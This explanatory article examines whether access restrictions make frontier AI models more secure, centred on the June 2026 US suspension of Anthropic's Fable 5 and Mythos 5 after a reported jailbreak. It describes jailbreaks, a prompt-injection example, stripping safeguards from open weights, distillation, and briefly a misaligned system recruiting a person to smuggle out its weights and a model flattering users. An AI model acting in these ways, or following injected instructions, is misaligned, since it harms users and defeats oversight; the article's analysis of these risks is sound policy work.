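# Whether restricting access to AI systems makes deployed models more secure

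## What access restrictions are and which security risks are at issue

An access restriction on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a rule or technical control that limits who may use the system. AI companies impose restrictions on their customers, governments on companies and whole populations, and employers on their staff. Security is a common reason. The most capable AI systems can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and some can help with advanced biology, so a company or government may want to keep these systems from people who would use them in attacks. But the same restrictions can also block people who want these abilities to protect computer networks or develop medicines.

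An AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that training has adjusted to turn an input into a useful output. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which take in text, including program code, and produce more of it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which is an application that combines the model with a user interface, data connections and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems with different risks, so a restriction can apply to a single chatbot or to the model wherever it runs.

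### Kinds of restriction and who can impose them

A developer can restrict access most completely by not releasing a model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, initially judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release. The developer's own staff still use an unreleased model.

Vetted access is one step down. The developer opens a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, according to its later model announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

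Identity checks require customers to prove only who they are, not why they want the model. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring some developers to provide a government ID before they could use certain advanced models. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes stricter checks for riskier topics. For moderately risky topics, a commercial service would verify users' identities for under $2 each, mainly to deter abuse and leave a trail for investigators. For the riskiest topics, users would need a professional certificate of the kind already used to regulate sensitive materials.

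Developers can also restrict access by location. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking traffic to its programming interface from countries it did not support, including China. Restrictions can also depend on nationality, regardless of where the user is. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for everyone. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control, a legal rule that requires a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter.

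A developer can let people use a model without releasing its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. Approved users could send text to the model through a web page or a programming interface, but they never received a copy. OpenAI did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people with their own copies would mass-produce disinformation.

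States and employers mostly restrict access through bans, which shut out a whole class of people. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot there on privacy grounds. In 2023, Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar services on company devices after employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. An employer's ban applies only to its own staff and devices. It is usually meant to protect the firm's secrets, and it neither changes the model nor is intended to.

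Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to use its power under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk and the provider offers to reduce that risk by other means, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. Although the law calls these requests, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with ordinary talks with companies about compliance, and may use the stronger powers where talks are not enough.

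These measures restrict access in different ways. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access decisions into which part of a model a developer shares, what users may do with it, and which group gets it. Samsung's ban changed only which group had access. OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 set all three. Only approved customers had access, they received the model's answers but not its weights, and they could use the model but not freely modify it.

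### Limits on users and limits on the model

A developer can also leave access open and change what the model will do for its users, a type of measure called a safeguard. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Shevlane distinguished early between restricting access and changing the model, using the example of a company that does not want its language model to diagnose patients. The company could use a "software-level" control, such as removing medical text from the training data, or a "procedural" one, such as vetting its customers and turning away anyone who wants a diagnosis.

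A classifier uses the text of a request and perhaps the requests around it, while vetting relies on the applicant's identity and stated purpose and reveals little about what the applicant will type six months later. This difference matters most for dual-use abilities, meaning those useful to both attackers and defenders. Finding software flaws is the standard example, because an engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may type the same question.

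Biology has a similar problem. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. This is a hard step in designing these viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos-class models beat sophisticated specialist models without being trained specifically for the task. The same skill that could improve gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

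Real systems combine both kinds of limit. In Anthropic's June 2026 launch, a user's level of access determined which safeguards applied. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, released under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, with the cybersecurity classifiers removed. Anthropic also planned to give biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place.

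Safeguards can also supply evidence for decisions about access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, lists access restrictions separately from safety training and monitoring, but adds that a developer could restrict access for a user who often sets off the monitors.

Safeguards fail chiefly through jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak is "universal" if it unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks and "narrow" if it unblocks only a few. It can be a single sentence, or an attacker can build it into a harness, the software around a model (tools, memory, search loops, checks) that turns its answers into completed work. What a model can do, for an attacker or anyone else, depends partly on this software, which the model's developer may never see.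 Harnesses are mostly ordinary engineering. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that gave them extra help, whereas Fable 5 finished it with a minimal one that supplied only vision.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether anyone can enforce a restriction after release depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the computers of its provider or a cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet. Amazon's cloud business offered Fable 5 to all its customers this way and Mythos 5 to a small group (AWS, 2026). Every request passes through machines that the provider or its partner controls, so they can log, limit or decline it, and can close the user's account.

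An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and then run without going through the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it couldn't withdraw existing copies, which would keep working.

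According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sites that host a model's files can delete them, which makes it harder for casual users to get a copy, but a motivated person can still find one that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

The safeguards on an open-weight model are weak for the same reason. A classifier is a separate program, so a user who runs the model on their own hardware can leave it out. Refusal behavior is trained into the weights, but further training on harmful examples can remove it, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Some developers try to make this harder, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is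 to make removing safeguards laborious.

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) describes seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. One is "gated" download, where a developer gives the weights only to approved applicants. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its LLaMA model, which it offered to researchers case by case. The weights leaked online about a week after Meta began taking applications. Shevlane had identified the underlying weakness a year earlier: people who share information cannot take it back, and the recipients can pass it on.

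Hosting a model does not guarantee its security either, because a thief who copies its weights can use it as if it were an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, if the rival has enough accounts and asks enough questions. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale distillation attempts, and one of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to detect them.

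### Three kinds of security risk

"Security" covers several dangers, and an argument for restricting access because of one may not apply to the others. Shah and colleagues classify harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because measures against a hostile user differ from measures against a hostile AI system. Security risks can be divided similarly, with an added category for attacks by outsiders on the AI system itself.

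The first kind of risk is that people use the model to do harm. A typical example is a user asking a model to help break into a power company's network. Anthropic was concerned about its Mythos-class models because they are skilled at finding flaws and can also carry out other parts of an intrusion, such as scouting the target and moving between machines inside a network.

The second kind of risk is attacks on the model and on the systems that people build with it. These include stealing the weights and secretly tampering with the model to plant a hidden behaviour. Hurel and colleagues add more ordinary routes, such as stolen login details and access that remains active after a contract has ended. The leak that worried Samsung is a related risk, because an intruder could steal confidential text held on an outside company's servers.

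Prompt injection is the attack on deployed models that ordinary users are most likely to encounter. An attacker puts instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant sort its mail, and a stranger sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the contract files. The stranger needs no account with the AI provider, and the user has done nothing wrong. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is typically the one trying to get past the safeguards.

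The third kind is harm from the model's own actions, where neither the user nor an outsider intends it. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent (they admit to using "knowingly" very broadly), from mistakes. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision.

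Shah and colleagues recommend "access control" as one of the measures against misalignment. They mean limiting what the AI system can reach, as a bank limits what an untrusted employee can open. Restricting users' access to the system is a different measure, even when it has the same name. The kinds of harm can also occur together. In one of their scenarios, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights.

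### What it takes for a restriction to lower risk

A restriction lowers security risk only if it prevents more harm than it causes. How much it prevents depends on the capability gain, which is what a model, or a jailbreak of it, lets an attacker do beyond what the other available models, tools and skills already allow. If a criminal who cannot use one model finds the same flaw just as quickly with another, the restriction has prevented no harm. Defenders' alternatives matter too, because a hospital's security team that loses its best tool and has no good substitute will leave some flaws open for longer, and the restriction will have caused any harm that results.

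Bengio and colleagues apply the same logic to releasing a model, defining the "marginal risk" of a release as how much it increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Kembery and colleagues argue that access that is too loose can let dangerous models spread permanently, while access that is too tight can delay the safety research that would make later models less dangerous. They concede that most work on the subject relies on theoretical harms and benefits because data are scarce.

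The test compares a model with what is already available, so its result can change over time. A restriction may pass in the month a model is released and fail a year later, when several developers offer the same ability. Still, regulators should not necessarily allow every release that adds little to what already exists. Bengio and colleagues warn that each new model may add an acceptable amount of risk to the one before, while the total grows well past what anyone would have accepted in a single step.

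## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. It had never done so before, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). All users lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days. Ten days before the shutdown, the White House had chosen voluntary vetting for models of this kind.

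### The executive order and the release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a vetting system. Officials would develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.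 Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days.

Developers did not have to take part, and the order expressly gave officials no authority to create a mandatory licence for new models. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to widen access by helping operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

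Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, when the agencies still had most of their 60 days left. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the planned date several times and the government had not objected. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* reported that outside researchers in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, also found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic still expected narrow jailbreaks, and said at launch that it could probably not make any model fully resistant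 to them.

The day after the release, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government stronger powers than the executive order did. Its proposal, described by Quartz (2026), would require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Two days later, the government stopped one of Anthropic's releases by other means.

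### The directive of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Using the bypass, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

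Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic kept the models online. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

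Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security immediately require a single company to get an export licence, without public rulemaking. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model.

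The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". US export regulations cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, a laboratory in California that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported the design to India under this rule. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

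The order barred only foreigners, but Anthropic turned the models off for all customers because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (a later section covers identity checks). Anthropic already barred use from China, but blocking users by location would not stop a Canadian working in Chicago. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring the company's own foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

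Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses a hosted model, so the government had to treat the use itself as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found that this broke with the department's guidance. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

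Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined Commerce's probable reply that a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. In a similar case, the regulations already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority "plausible". Some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they help people carry out cyberattacks. But a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

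Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, to bar all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI and cryptocurrency "czar", gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. In the passages Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that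 none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if such a finding were generally treated as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nearly all new releases by leading developers would stop. In its 30 June post, Anthropic described the output as routine defensive work that exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. But the post also disclosed the exploit code, which the company had left out of its statement on the night of the shutdown.

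Both sides accept that the bypass worked, and accounts from each say that Amodei declined to pull the model. They dispute how much the bypass mattered, and the public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, which is a reason for some caution. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those other public models pose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). A broad group of technology experts also criticised the order.

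The government has not published the evidence for its view. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

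Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would make the government's case much stronger. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

The order may also have been political. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute, and the public record does not show whether there was one.

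### The return of Mythos 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press) notes that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff got the same exemption. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

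Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This is understandable, because a jailbreak matters most where the developer does not know its users, and every user of Mythos 5 belonged to an organisation that someone had checked. But the government had also changed its test for access, from citizenship on 12 June to employer two weeks later. A French engineer at a listed American utility could use Mythos 5, while an American with an ordinary Claude account still could not use Fable 5.

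OpenAI announced on the same day that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. O'Brien reported that OpenAI had not named any of them. This time the government made a request instead of sending an export letter, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Lutnick two days earlier. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own risk threshold, although combining the model with other tools might bring unforeseen risks. It called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with no law or process behind the choice. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on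 9 July.

### The terms of restoration

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report any malicious use it found to officials, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

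Anthropic committed to giving government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the testers. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Separately, it trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report and began drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most of these measures concern testing and safeguards, and none of the commitments limits who may use Fable 5.

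Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the part of Commerce that assesses models thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted Commerce's order. The two positions are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But only Anthropic's account of the judgement is public. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, within days of the June executive order officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, so outsiders cannot check what the testers found or how they qualified it.

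### Rules and practice since July

In early August, the White House said the voluntary vetting framework was complete but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The capability threshold is classified, and only participating companies may see the rest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court to obtain it.

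Two people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August said the government would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The review therefore leaves out the models that no one can recall after release.

How voluntary the rest is depends on what happens to a company that declines. An administration official told Axios in June that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. At least one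 more developer has cooperated. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Since then the administration has turned to the companies' internal controls. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the pact also covers protection against AI systems gaining unauthorised access. The White House published the pact's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal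 standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

### The effect on security

Neither the government nor Anthropic has reported any measured change in attacks while the models were offline. Eighteen days would be a short time to detect one, and attackers could still use every other model they had been using. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece published in the days after the order, argued that the shutdown had not improved safety at all. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 while it was down, and Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique before the model came back online. However, the lasting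 fix was a change to the safeguards, which Anthropic could have made with the model online. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have made it as quickly without the order.

The quick reversal is consistent with both accounts of the trigger. Perhaps the flaw was serious and the government relented once Anthropic had fixed it, which would fit Lutnick's remark on 26 June that the company's work had "yielded significant progress". Or perhaps the flaw was minor, and officials backed down because of industry criticism and worry about foreign competitors, as several outlets suggested. The risk evaluation that Kessler described to Congress might show which account is right, but the government has not released it.

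## The case for restricting access

The case for restricting access rests on four claims: some models give attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, delaying access lets defenders repair software first, a provider can supervise a hosted model but cannot recall released weights, and developers cannot predict before release everything people will get a model to do. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, and they support somewhat different kinds of restriction. The case does not depend on whether the June order was justified.

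### Structured access

In 2022, Shevlane used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model without giving them its weights, which are a file they could copy. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. AI researchers were then mostly debating which of their models and code to publish, and Shevlane thought that question was too narrow.

Supporters of restricting access argue that publishing only part of the information works poorly for dual-use technology, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

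Structured access needs controls on who may use the model and for what, and controls on copying and modification so that users can't get around those limits. Hosting the model makes both easier to enforce, because users have no copy to alter.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that restricting access gives AI companies too much power and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. So far the companies have made most of the decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and that selective access also lets the companies sell their most dangerous products.

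### Abilities that attackers lack

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made the strongest public argument for restricting access. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human direction, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Few people have the skill to find such flaws, which has helped keep them hidden, and a model that does the same work cheaply removes that protection.

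The case for restricting access has some outside support. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (reported in Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). In September, OpenAI rated its own Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

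The claim justifies a restriction only if attackers are held back by a lack of skill and the model is well ahead of anything else they can get. A strong model can meet these conditions in general but not for a particular misuse. When Anthropic checked the one exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5, every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

The ability also has to come from the model rather than the harness. Riegler and colleagues put a tiny model into a harness with hand-written detection rules, a stock of known exploits and a tool that confirms crashes. The model and harness together found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the model found none that a crash confirmed. They conclude that restricting a model is "necessary but not sufficient". But finding nine planted flaws is very different from finding a 27-year-old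 bug in OpenBSD, so the experiment does not show that a good harness can replace a model like Mythos.

### Time for defenders to repair software

Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview before long, and designed Project Glasswing to use the time until then. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Many of the partners make widely used software, so one repair can protect every customer who installs it.

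In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company chose them by how much harm an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would end the head start (a later section examines that estimate).

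OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) likewise argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare, and that trusted defenders should get strong models before attackers use AI at scale.

A head start helps only if the fixes reach people's machines. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and patching them. If that work takes longer than the head start, attackers with their own models will find many of the same flaws unpatched. The defenders who need the tools must also be admitted to the programme. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 after the June expansion.

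### Supervision of hosted models

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on the control that hosting gives them, though they began quite differently.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to give everyone Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The release was consistent with that statement because Fable 5's classifiers blocked the dangerous abilities, along with a good deal of harmless work. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything dangerous. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

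Anthropic took the same approach in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the alternative to a very broad classifier was to delay public access by weeks or months. Vetted access makes a classifier that broad easier to defend, because professionals whose work the public version blocks can seek access to the restricted version. In this case, restricting one version helps the company release the other.

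OpenAI began by checking identity, because a request alone does not reveal intent. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offered fewer refusals to people who verified their identity, and $10 million in credits for defensive work. By April the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria and more automated checks. Anthropic had picked its partners by the importance of their software, while OpenAI wanted defenders to be able to qualify for access.

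OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares three levels of access using requests about a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. The version for verified defenders wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to try it on a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialists, also agreed to the live test.

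In August OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together. Its new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, against 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Sol with the lower level of vetted access. These figures mostly measure how often each model refuses. On tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at some tasks and worse at others, and Sol did best on the harder of two exploit-writing tests at that test's standard length. The public model therefore already has much of the ability that OpenAI restricts, so the restriction is only as effective as that model's refusals.

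Both companies have since moved to formal tiers. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak, its renamed programme, as of the end of November and the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens up | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, secure login |
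| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Evidence of security work, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Joint review with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals need an identity check and a physical security key |
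| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and flaw research | Separate approval, and another for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

Anthropic has widened access to its models considerably since April. Every tier now includes the latest Mythos models, so an independent bug hunter with a paid account, a passport and a phone camera can apply for the access that about 50 organisations had in the spring, though with some safeguards still on. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI restricts access to its newest models more tightly. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra still apply to everyone without Red approval.

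Anthropic also considers where an applicant operates and whom it serves. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access. It also states that Anthropic will be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

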